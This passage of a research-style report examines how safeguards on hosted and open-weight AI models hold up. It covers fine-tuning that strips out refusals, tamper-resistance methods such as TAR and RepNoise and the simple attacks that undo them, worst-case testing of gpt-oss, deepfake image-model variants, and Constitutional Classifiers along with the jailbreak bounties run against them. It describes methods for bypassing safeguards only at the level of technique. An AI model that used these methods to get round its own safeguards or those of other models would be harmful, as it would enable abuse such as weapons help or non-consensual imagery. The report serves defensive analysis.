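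| API | Also the system instructions, some settings and the surrounding software | The customer's requests and results, which it normally keeps for up to 30 days | Some do, and others differ | The customer |
| Another company's product | Only what that company offers | The company's requests, but individual users only if the company labels them | As for the API, plus any filters the company adds | One labelled user, or the whole company |
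| Fine-tuning service | Also the examples that change the model's weights | The training examples as well | As for the API, plus checks on the training | The customer, or the new model before it goes into use |

### From the app to the API

A provider controls everything in its own app except what the user types and uploads. It can run every request through the same filters, link requests to an account and close that account.

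API customers write their own software, so they don't depend on the buttons in the provider's app. OpenAI's *Image generation* describes an API function that edits an existing picture according to a written request, although OpenAI may require a customer to verify its organisation first. A developer with access to such a function can build an "edit image" button even if the provider has removed the one in its own app.

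The provider still runs the model, so it can filter API requests too. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes automated checks that may delay or withhold replies in its chat app ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and the API. But OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* notes that the API's safeguards against cybersecurity misuse differ from those in Codex.

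Image filters differ as well. When OpenAI first offered its image model gpt-image-1 through the API, it said the model had the same guardrails there as in ChatGPT, but it also gave developers a less restrictive filter setting. OpenAI shut that model down in October 2026, but its API reference still lists the setting. The API is not necessarily more permissive than ChatGPT. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complains that the API, even on the less restrictive setting, rejected an image request that always succeeded in ChatGPT. Nobody has verified the complaint, but it illustrates why testers need to try the same requests through each interface.

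Providers also have a limited ability to review past API use. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include requests and replies. Some approved customers can choose "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of the logs. OpenAI can still check those customers' requests as they arrive, and it reserves the right to retain suspicious content from particular customers when investigating severe risks. It also scans every uploaded image for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for human review, whatever the customer's settings. These exceptions would not normally cover a bikini edit of an adult colleague, so if the filters let one through for a zero-retention customer, OpenAI would probably have no copy to examine when the colleague complained.

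### Products built on the API

A product that another company builds on an API can expose much less than the API itself. Shevlane describes a chatbot whose maker inserts each question into a longer prompt that shows the model how to answer mathematics questions and decline others. The API provider can monitor those requests and notice if the chatbot starts to cover more than its maker promised. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends having users choose from a fixed list where possible, because free text gives them more room for misuse. A photo app that offers only a list of backgrounds gives users almost no way to ask for a bikini edit, even if the image model behind it could make one.

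However, the company building the product decides how narrow to make it. OpenAI recommends that these companies require users to log in and give users a way to report problems. It also offers a free moderation tool that scores text and images for several kinds of harm, but companies can build their own filter instead. A company can request these scores together with a reply, but the scores don't stop the model from writing it. OpenAI tells companies to review the scores before showing the reply to a user.

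A provider may also be unable to tell end users apart, because all their requests come from the company's account. OpenAI addresses this with safety identifiers, a separate code for each end user that the company attaches to that person's requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them.

Suppose a photo app has 50,000 users and five of them repeatedly make abusive requests. If the app sends the provider an identifier for each user, the provider can block those five. Otherwise, it must either cut off all 50,000 or let the abuse continue while it presses the app's company to act. OpenAI warns that it may suspend a whole organisation over suspicious cybersecurity requests if the organisation sends no identifiers. For high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI first returns errors and sends the company a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than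 seven days, it ends the company's access to the model. Blocking one person works only if the company stops that person from opening a new account.

The app in the Tennessee teenagers' lawsuit would belong to this group if, as they allege, it ran on xAI's model. Removing the edit button from X would not have changed that app.

### Why fine-tuning is a separate risk

A fine-tuning customer can change a model's trained behaviour, which an ordinary API customer cannot. The customer uploads example requests and replies, the provider uses them to update the weights of a private copy of the model, and the customer uses that copy through the API. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at 10 examples and suggests starting with 50.

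Such small numbers can be enough to undo refusal training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, on 10 harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20. They then tested it on 330 harmful requests that weren't in the training examples, across 11 categories, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The share with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. As with Llama 2 in the experiment described earlier, so little training must mostly have exposed abilities the model already had. GPT-4 judged whether the replies broke the rules on acceptable use, so the result doesn't show how accurate the replies were or how useful they would have been to a criminal.

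Refusals also weakened when the training data contained no harmful examples. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the model gave the most harmful kind of reply to 31.8% of the test requests, up from 5.5%. A company could therefore weaken a model's refusals by accident and pass the weaker version on to all its users.

Qi and colleagues tried adding examples of refusals to the training data, which a provider could do automatically. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples alone, the rate of the most harmful replies was 91.8%. Mixing in 100 refusals reduced it to 23.0%, still more than ten times the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

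Providers now check fine-tuning at two points. Before training, Microsoft screens the customer's examples, and the job fails if they contain harmful content above a set severity. OpenAI also screens training files, and its filter may reject harmless ones. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that the filter rejected a file that broke no rules, though outsiders cannot check this.

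After a customer fine-tunes a model, OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including sexual content, threats and instructions for illegal acts. If too many replies fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft also tests fine-tuned models for harmful replies before customers can deploy them. These tests can catch problems that screening the training data for harmful examples would miss, because harmless data can also weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues found that both data screening and tests after training can miss harmful changes.

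The provider also keeps a fuller record of fine-tuning than of some ordinary API use. OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention for fine-tuning jobs, so even a customer that has it for other requests leaves a record of its fine-tuning.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026 it stopped new jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it did the same for those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure, so it may have more to do with cost or demand than with safety. Fewer people can now use fine-tuning to weaken the refusals of OpenAI's models, but customers can still fine-tune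 through another provider or download an open-weight model.

### When users move elsewhere

Closing one route leaves the others open, so how much harm this prevents depends partly on displacement, the share of blocked harmful use that moves to another route or model. Good figures on displacement are lacking. Bengio and colleagues note that harms such as non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited.

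Suppose that one interface produces 70% of all harmful images and its operator closes it. Of its users, 60% move elsewhere, and 90% of their requests succeed there. If everyone keeps making the same number of requests, the remaining volume, as a share of the original, is

remaining volume = (1 − s) + s × m × p = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.678

Here s is the closed interface's share of harmful images, m is the share of its users who move elsewhere, and p is the share of their requests that succeed there. The number of harmful images falls by about 32%, less than half the interface's 70% share.

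The number of images is not the same as the amount of harm, however. Suppose that the closed interface posted every image publicly, as Grok's reply bot did, that images made elsewhere stay private, and that a public image does twice as much harm as a private one. Counting a public image as 1 and a private one as 0.5 gives

harm before = 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85

harm after = 0.678 × 0.5 = 0.339

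Closing the interface reduces total harm by about 60%, even though most of its users carry on elsewhere. This depends on their new images staying private. If those users posted all their new images publicly, the remaining harm would be 0.378 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.528, a reduction of only 38%.

The calculation also treats all users alike, but the most determined users are probably the most likely to move and the most active. If the 60% who move had made 90% of the images on the closed interface, the remaining volume would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.867, a fall of only 13%.

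A provider can improve these figures by extending its filters to the interfaces that stay open. This example keeps the original assumptions and adds that everyone who moves switches to another interface from the same provider, while the 30% of images that never came from the closed interface are made with other companies' models. If new filters stopped two thirds of the images that the users who moved would otherwise make, the remaining volume would drop from 0.678 to 0.30 + 0.378 ÷ 3 = 0.426, a total reduction of about 57%. The filters would not affect anyone who had moved to another company's model.

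## What changes when the weights can be downloaded?

When a company restricts its hosted model, some users may turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control that hosting provides and cannot regain it over downloaded copies.

### What the developer gives up

Casper and colleagues note that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish separate filter models to go with their open-weight models. But anyone who runs the main model themselves writes the system instructions and can leave the filter off.

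The developer also can't see how people use a downloaded model. If someone uses one to edit a photo of a colleague to show them in a bikini, no company has a log of the request or an account to close. A licence can forbid such edits, but the developer can act on a breach only if it learns of it.

The developer also can't take back a model that people have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released that August. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone install it. Sharing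 sites can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere.

Anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights can be downloaded, and no provider screens the training examples or tests the result. One person can remove the safeguards and share the modified copy with everyone else. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse may only need to find and download one. A defence built into the weights therefore has to hold against the most skilled person who tries to remove it.

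### What users gain

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers to summarise medical notes, so patient records never reach an AI company. The same privacy also protects someone making abusive images, and a developer cannot offer it only to the hospital.

Open weights also save money. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues point out that people with far smaller budgets can build on a published model, for instance by adapting it to a minority language that large companies neglect. Users also depend less on one company's decisions. When OpenAI retires a model, its customers will lose the versions they fine-tuned from it, but somebody who fine-tuned a downloaded model can keep running it as long as they have a suitable computer.

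Downloadable weights help researchers a great deal. Deeb and Roger could test whether unlearning had removed facts from Llama 3 8B only because they could retrain the model, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best of its time. However, people can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, avoiding the provider's monitoring that would make the search harder.

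### Training a model to resist tampering

If a model's only safeguards are in its weights, those safeguards need to survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method in which developers attack the model during training and adjust it so that the attacks fail.

TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. In each round, the developer makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on harmful text, as an attacker would. The developer then works out which change to the copy's weights would have made the attack less successful, and applies that change to the original. Each round averages over several simulated attacks, and the process repeats many times. Training minimises

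L = λ₁ × (average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low if the attacked copy is still useless for harm, L_retain is low if the original keeps its ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. The retain term is needed because overwriting the weights with noise would make any model perfectly resistant.

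The choice of L_TR made a large difference. An obvious choice is to make the attacked copy's error on harmful text as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered quickly. For hazardous knowledge, they got better results by rewarding uncertainty, which they measured as entropy:

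H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the probability the model assigns to one possible next token. If there were only four possible tokens and the attacked copy gave each a probability of 0.25, H would be 2 bits, the maximum. If it gave one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H would be about 0.24 bits. Training for high entropy teaches the model to stay close to guessing even after an attack, and with this measure the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

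Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, including many that differed from those in training. They reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps, far more than earlier safeguards did. They assumed an attacker with a limited computing budget and did not test attacks that work through unusual requests.

### Why the first results looked too good

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) soon found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, that TAR was easier to undo than these tests suggested. They quote a version of the TAR paper that claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps. They also re-examined RepNoise, an earlier defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful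 examples.

Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with the original code, data and model, changing only whether the order of the training examples could vary randomly. They ran each attack five times. At two of the training settings, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the same model without the defence. TAR also failed when they repeated its own tests with different random starting points. Small changes to the fine-tuning or to the wording of the test questions could have similar effects.

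Chance matters because an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If a single attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A researcher who runs the attack only once will probably see it fail and may conclude that the defence works.

Qi and colleagues compare evaluating a safeguard to certifying a safe. One common rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. That claim is useful because it is narrow, and they ask developers to state just as precisely which attacks a safeguard resists. They also accept that the safeguards TAR and RepNoise may make some attacks require more resources, and that later versions could do better.

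As with data filtering, even a defence that lasts for thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost an attacker little to undo.

### Getting past the defence without fine-tuning

TAR and similar defences concentrate on fine-tuning, but a model with a latent harmful capability has already learned most of what it needs, so an attacker has little to teach it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether people could reach that capability without fine-tuning.

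They built protected versions of several small open-weight models using TAR and SEAM. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. They then applied two methods that require few resources and that other researchers had already described, and had another language model judge whether each reply was harmful. The table gives the results of the more effective method on Llama 3.1 8B for three standard collections of harmful requests.

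| Safeguard | BeaverTails, before and after | AdvBench, before and after | HarmBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13%, 85% | 5%, 97% | 7%, 97% |
| SEAM | 2%, 73% | 0%, 96% | 1%, 93% |
| TAR | 5%, 26% | 4%, 62% | 29%, 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise the effect on protected models as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% comes from a smaller model protected with TAR. The "below 10%" figure doesn't hold on HarmBench, where the TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of requests before anyone attacked it.

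SEAM offered almost no protection on two of the three collections. TAR did better, and on BeaverTails its rate of harmful answers was less than a third of the rate for ordinary refusal training. But TAR's results are uncertain, because the paper gives both 33% and 77%, in different tables, for what should be the same measurement on HarmBench.

Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the method worked on it. One variant chosen at random usually did far worse, but ten variants chosen in advance using other requests achieved, on average, 85% of the full effect, so an attacker would not need to try all 96. The judge did not rate how accurate or useful the replies were.

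The knowledge behind the harmful answers seems to have stayed in the weights, as with refusal training and unlearning. Kuo and colleagues also found that protected models generally became worse at following ordinary instructions. When they also trained the models to resist one of the two methods, the success of both fell by 10% to 20%.

### Testing the worst case before release

Safeguards in the weights may not last, so a developer needs to know what the model could do without them. Developers had often reported how frequently their open-weight models refused harmful requests, but that figure applies only until somebody changes the model. OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before releasing it, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

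OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then played that attacker, using the company's own training system for reasoning models. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. They trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

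OpenAI's o3, a closed model, served as a comparison with a known level of risk, since OpenAI had judged it to be below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Three open-weight comparison models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, showed what people could already download.

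The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. On four other tests that the non-profit SecureBio helped run, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin.

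Refusals are a poor measure of risk for an open-weight model. On a biology test that required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

Fine-tuning made much less difference in cybersecurity. Scores on the professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. Removing refusals did not help because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools.

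OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI then released the original model and kept the harmful fine-tuned versions private.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, but it probably underestimates what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools basic. They also did not try adding back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out before training. On the other hand, gpt-oss may add even less to what people could already do than the scores suggest, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models for harm before comparing them. OpenAI, which had an interest in releasing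 the model, also designed the tests, ran most of them and judged the result.

Few other developers had reported anything similar by October 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released that year, and of six image and video generators, several of them commonly used for deepfakes. Only OpenAI reported tests of harmful modification, in its documentation for gpt-oss, and none of the 16 developers' documents mentioned training to resist it. A developer may have done such work without publishing it.

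### Modified image models in circulation

People already modify open-weight image generators to depict real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, analysed the public descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. It found almost 35,000 downloadable variants made for deepfakes, mostly on Civitai. Of these, 96% targeted women, and many descriptions signalled an intent to make non-consensual intimate images.

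Most of these models, each made to depict a particular person, were variants of Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open-weight image generators. Making a variant can take as few as 20 pictures of the person and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. This little training is enough because it only has to add one face to what the generator can already do.

The number of variants is a poor measure of harm, because one variant may go unused while another produces thousands of images. The count also omits variants that people keep private or share elsewhere. But it shows that many people had the skill and motive to make such models well before the wave of Grok images in January 2026. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have also become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

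The variants were still available even though they broke the sharing sites' rules. Casper and colleagues explain that a site with very many models struggles to identify the ones that violate its policies. Developers can put a hidden mark in a model's weights so that others can recognise models derived from it, but common changes such as fine-tuning or merging two models can make current marks undetectable. Removing a model from a large site should still deter people who would not search further.

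### How long a restriction on a closed model lasts

Restricting a closed model limits access to a capability only until people can download another model that has it. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026, mostly from 2025 data, that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of leading open-weight ones. They used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines 39 tests into one score. Casper and colleagues put the lead at 6 to 12 months. By mid-2026, estimates ranged from 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

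If no comparable open-weight model exists yet, a rough estimate of the time a restriction buys is

time bought = L − d

Restricting a capability in a closed model delays access to it only until an open-weight model matches it. If that match comes nine months after the closed model's release, a provider that restricts the capability on the day of release gains nine months, and one that waits four months gains five. Defenders can use that time, for example to repair software flaws before attackers have an equally capable model of their own.

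OpenAI has treated its hosted system ChatGPT Agent as High in biology since July 2025. A lag of 3 to 12 months would put open-weight models at a similar level of general ability between October 2025 and July 2026. This does not show that they had reached High in biology, because the lag for one dangerous skill can differ from the lag on a general index, and treating a system as High can be a precaution. Still, OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss applies to a model from August 2025 and may not hold for later releases. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

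For someone who wants to do harm, the lag may be shorter than these estimates, because a somewhat weaker open-weight model that never refuses may be more useful than a closed one with safeguards. Fine-tuning for the task can narrow the gap further. On the SecureBio tests, OpenAI's fine-tuning brought gpt-oss roughly level with o3, a closed model released four months earlier. If a closed model's weights were stolen, the delay would end at once, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

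The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware and some skill to run, which lengthens the delay. A restriction can therefore still stop casual users after determined ones have found a replacement.

When X restricted Grok, people could already make sexualised images of real people with open-weight generators and thousands of variants, though some of these produced less convincing pictures or took more effort. The restriction came too late to delay the capability's arrival, so it could only have prevented harm by making abuse less convenient and less public.

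## How well do safeguards on a hosted model hold?

The provider of a hosted model can add safeguards to those in the weights. Leading providers now place several safeguards in a row, and a harmful request has to get past all of them. The best of these systems take skilled testers hours to defeat, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a way past every system it has tested.

### The safeguards in the order a request meets them

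A provider can check an account before the user sends a prompt. It may ask for a payment card or proof of identity, or estimate the user's age, and set different rules accordingly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tighter limits on sexual content and several other subjects for users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Account checks miss people with a clean history, and someone who wants a bikini edit of a colleague may well be a paying adult with no record of misuse.

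The request then reaches an input classifier, a model that labels requests as acceptable or harmful. It can stop a plain request for nerve-agent instructions before the main model answers. It does worse when the words alone don't reveal the harm. An instruction about clothing may be harmless when applied to a cartoon but abusive when applied to a colleague's photo, so an image service has to check the text and the picture together.

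If the classifier lets the request through, the model itself may refuse. OpenAI tested its models' cybersecurity refusals with a set of jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage because, according to its system card, OpenAI built such test sets from attacks designed to work on earlier models. However, half the prompts in the system card's tests came from an attacking model that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise that attacker's prompts.

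An output classifier checks what the model produces, which helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer. A text classifier usually has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen, whereas an image filter can check the whole picture before the user sees it. The filter may detect a realistic image of a woman in a bikini, but it can't determine whether she agreed to the edit.

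Some misuse is visible only across many requests. A single question about a toxin could come from a student, and a single swimwear edit from someone retouching a holiday photo. An account that requests such edits to pictures of 30 classmates is much more suspicious. OpenAI combines safety signals from separate conversations for this reason. This kind of monitoring misses people who spread their requests over several accounts or providers.

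The last step is to suspend the account or report its owner to the authorities. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists "actor level enforcement" separately from its conversation monitor. Enforcement often comes after some harm has occurred, and a banned user may open another account. However, it exposes users to a penalty, while a blocked request only means they have to try again.

Several layers of safeguards are much stronger than one only if they fail on different attacks. If a model and an output classifier each fail to stop 10% of attacks, 1% will get past both when their failures are independent, but 10% will when both fail on the same attacks.

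### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that set out permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, the chemical rules allow the model to explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

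Anthropic trains the classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests covering every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating and rewording them and by adding known kinds of jailbreak.
3. Another model invents new attacks, which become further training examples.
4. The researchers add a large pool of harmless requests and answers from contractors, then fine-tune language models to tell harmful text from harmless text.

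The output classifier estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Training minimises

L = λ × L_text + (B₁ + B₂ + … + B_T)

Each B is the penalty for a wrong estimate after one token, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. L_text is the error in predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. Including L_text keeps the classifier's general language ability from deteriorating. Once an estimate passes a chosen threshold, the system stops the answer.

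Anthropic first tested a strict prototype. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on the great majority of harmful requests in a subject, and offered up to $15,000. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none got all ten in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. A good classifier can still fail because of the software around it. One report seemed to succeed because a programming error showed testers up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

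The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers built a more practical version and tested it on automated attacks that they had kept out of training. The model refused 14% of these attacks without classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the stricter prototype, and the modest increases in refusals and compute were measured on the later version, so the study doesn't show that one system was both as robust as the prototype and as practical as the later version.

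### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that testers could exploit the separation between the classifier that checked requests and the one that checked answers. Some requests looked harmless until the model began to answer, and some answers looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. These attacks also made the model less useful. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attacks' scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

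An "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request, replaced the separate classifiers. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute. A check that needed less compute therefore screened exchanges first, and the exchange classifier examined only the suspicious ones.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations the model produces while answering. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those activations. The researchers calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

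A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push such a probe towards a 50% estimate of harm for that sentence in both. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could treat the shared opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

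The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, the classifier gives it −3, and the threshold is 0. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which is below the threshold, so the answer would go through. Combining the two works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

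The table compares four versions. A "high-risk" attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | High-risk attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
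| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a later build of the 2025 design, which explains why it refused less than the original. The compute savings are large and convincing. If the first system increased compute use by about as much as the original did, the last would increase it by less than 1%.

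The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the bounty's terms and questions changed.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the usual detail. The bounty programme had produced the same result for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. So a bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak shows only that the filter resisted the people who took part, who may not be the most capable attackers.

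### What providers reported later in 2026

Anthropic's filters now cover cybersecurity as well as weapons. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June, Anthropic calls the model's classifiers effective at detecting cybersecurity use. It also judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons, so the filters matter a great deal.

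Broader filters stop more legitimate work. *Anthropic says these topics are too dangerous to let its Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company deliberately made Fable 5's filters stricter than ideal, and that they wrongly intervened in under 5% of test sessions. That rate could be far higher than the weapons filter's 0.05%, but the two aren't directly comparable because a session may contain many requests. By Anthropic's own account, external testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours.

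For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic narrowed the cybersecurity filter. According to the security company NeuralTrust, users may now look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. This is a sensible approximation because people who have the source code often maintain it, but defenders also need to examine programs they bought. The commentator thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the classifiers intervened in 5% of one benchmark, down from 42%, with little change in measured resistance to attacks.

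### How much effort it takes to defeat them

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, using a weakness that was already public. The second took over 7 hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

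Most of this progress has been in biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found it much easier to defeat safeguards in other subjects, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes robustness mainly to the effort companies put into their defences.

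The problem extends to cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI tested GPT-5.5 in 2026 and needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request in the test, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

The hours that AISI and Anthropic report for attacks on safeguards are not comparable, because AISI used its own experts on several companies' systems, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack Anthropic's systems, and the two set different standards for success. AISI also notes that its measure doesn't capture whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Hours of expert work may become a less useful measure because AISI announced an automated technique in February 2026 that produces universal jailbreaks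 for the best-defended systems.

### Coverage across products and subjects

A filter protects only the interfaces and customers to which the provider applies it, so the provider needs equivalent protection on every hosted route.

Extending coverage can be worth more than improving the filter. Imagine that 80% of harmful requests arrive through an app whose filter stops 95% of them, and the other 20% arrive through an unfiltered API. The share stopped is

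0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0 = 76%

Improving the app's filter to 99% raises the total to about 79%, while applying the original filter to the API as well raises it to 95%. The difference would be larger if users blocked in the app moved to the API.

Documented differences between one company's products are often more complicated than a filter missing from one of them. As described earlier, OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards differ between its API and Codex. Astra also has a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. The API is stricter in this case, because the task stops. AISI does warn that some interfaces lack certain safeguards, but it doesn't name the products.

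Protection can also vary by model. Anthropic gives Claude Sonnet 5 cybersecurity safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cybersecurity than Mythos 5. For chemical and biological misuse, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports the same protections for Sonnet 5.5 as for Opus 5. Lighter safeguards on a weaker model are reasonable if the developer has measured its abilities well, but later elicitation may show that the model can do more than the tests found.

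A classifier's protection also depends on which subjects it covers. Anthropic's weapons classifiers would allow the bikini edit even if they worked perfectly, because their constitution has no rules about photos of colleagues.

### The cost to legitimate users

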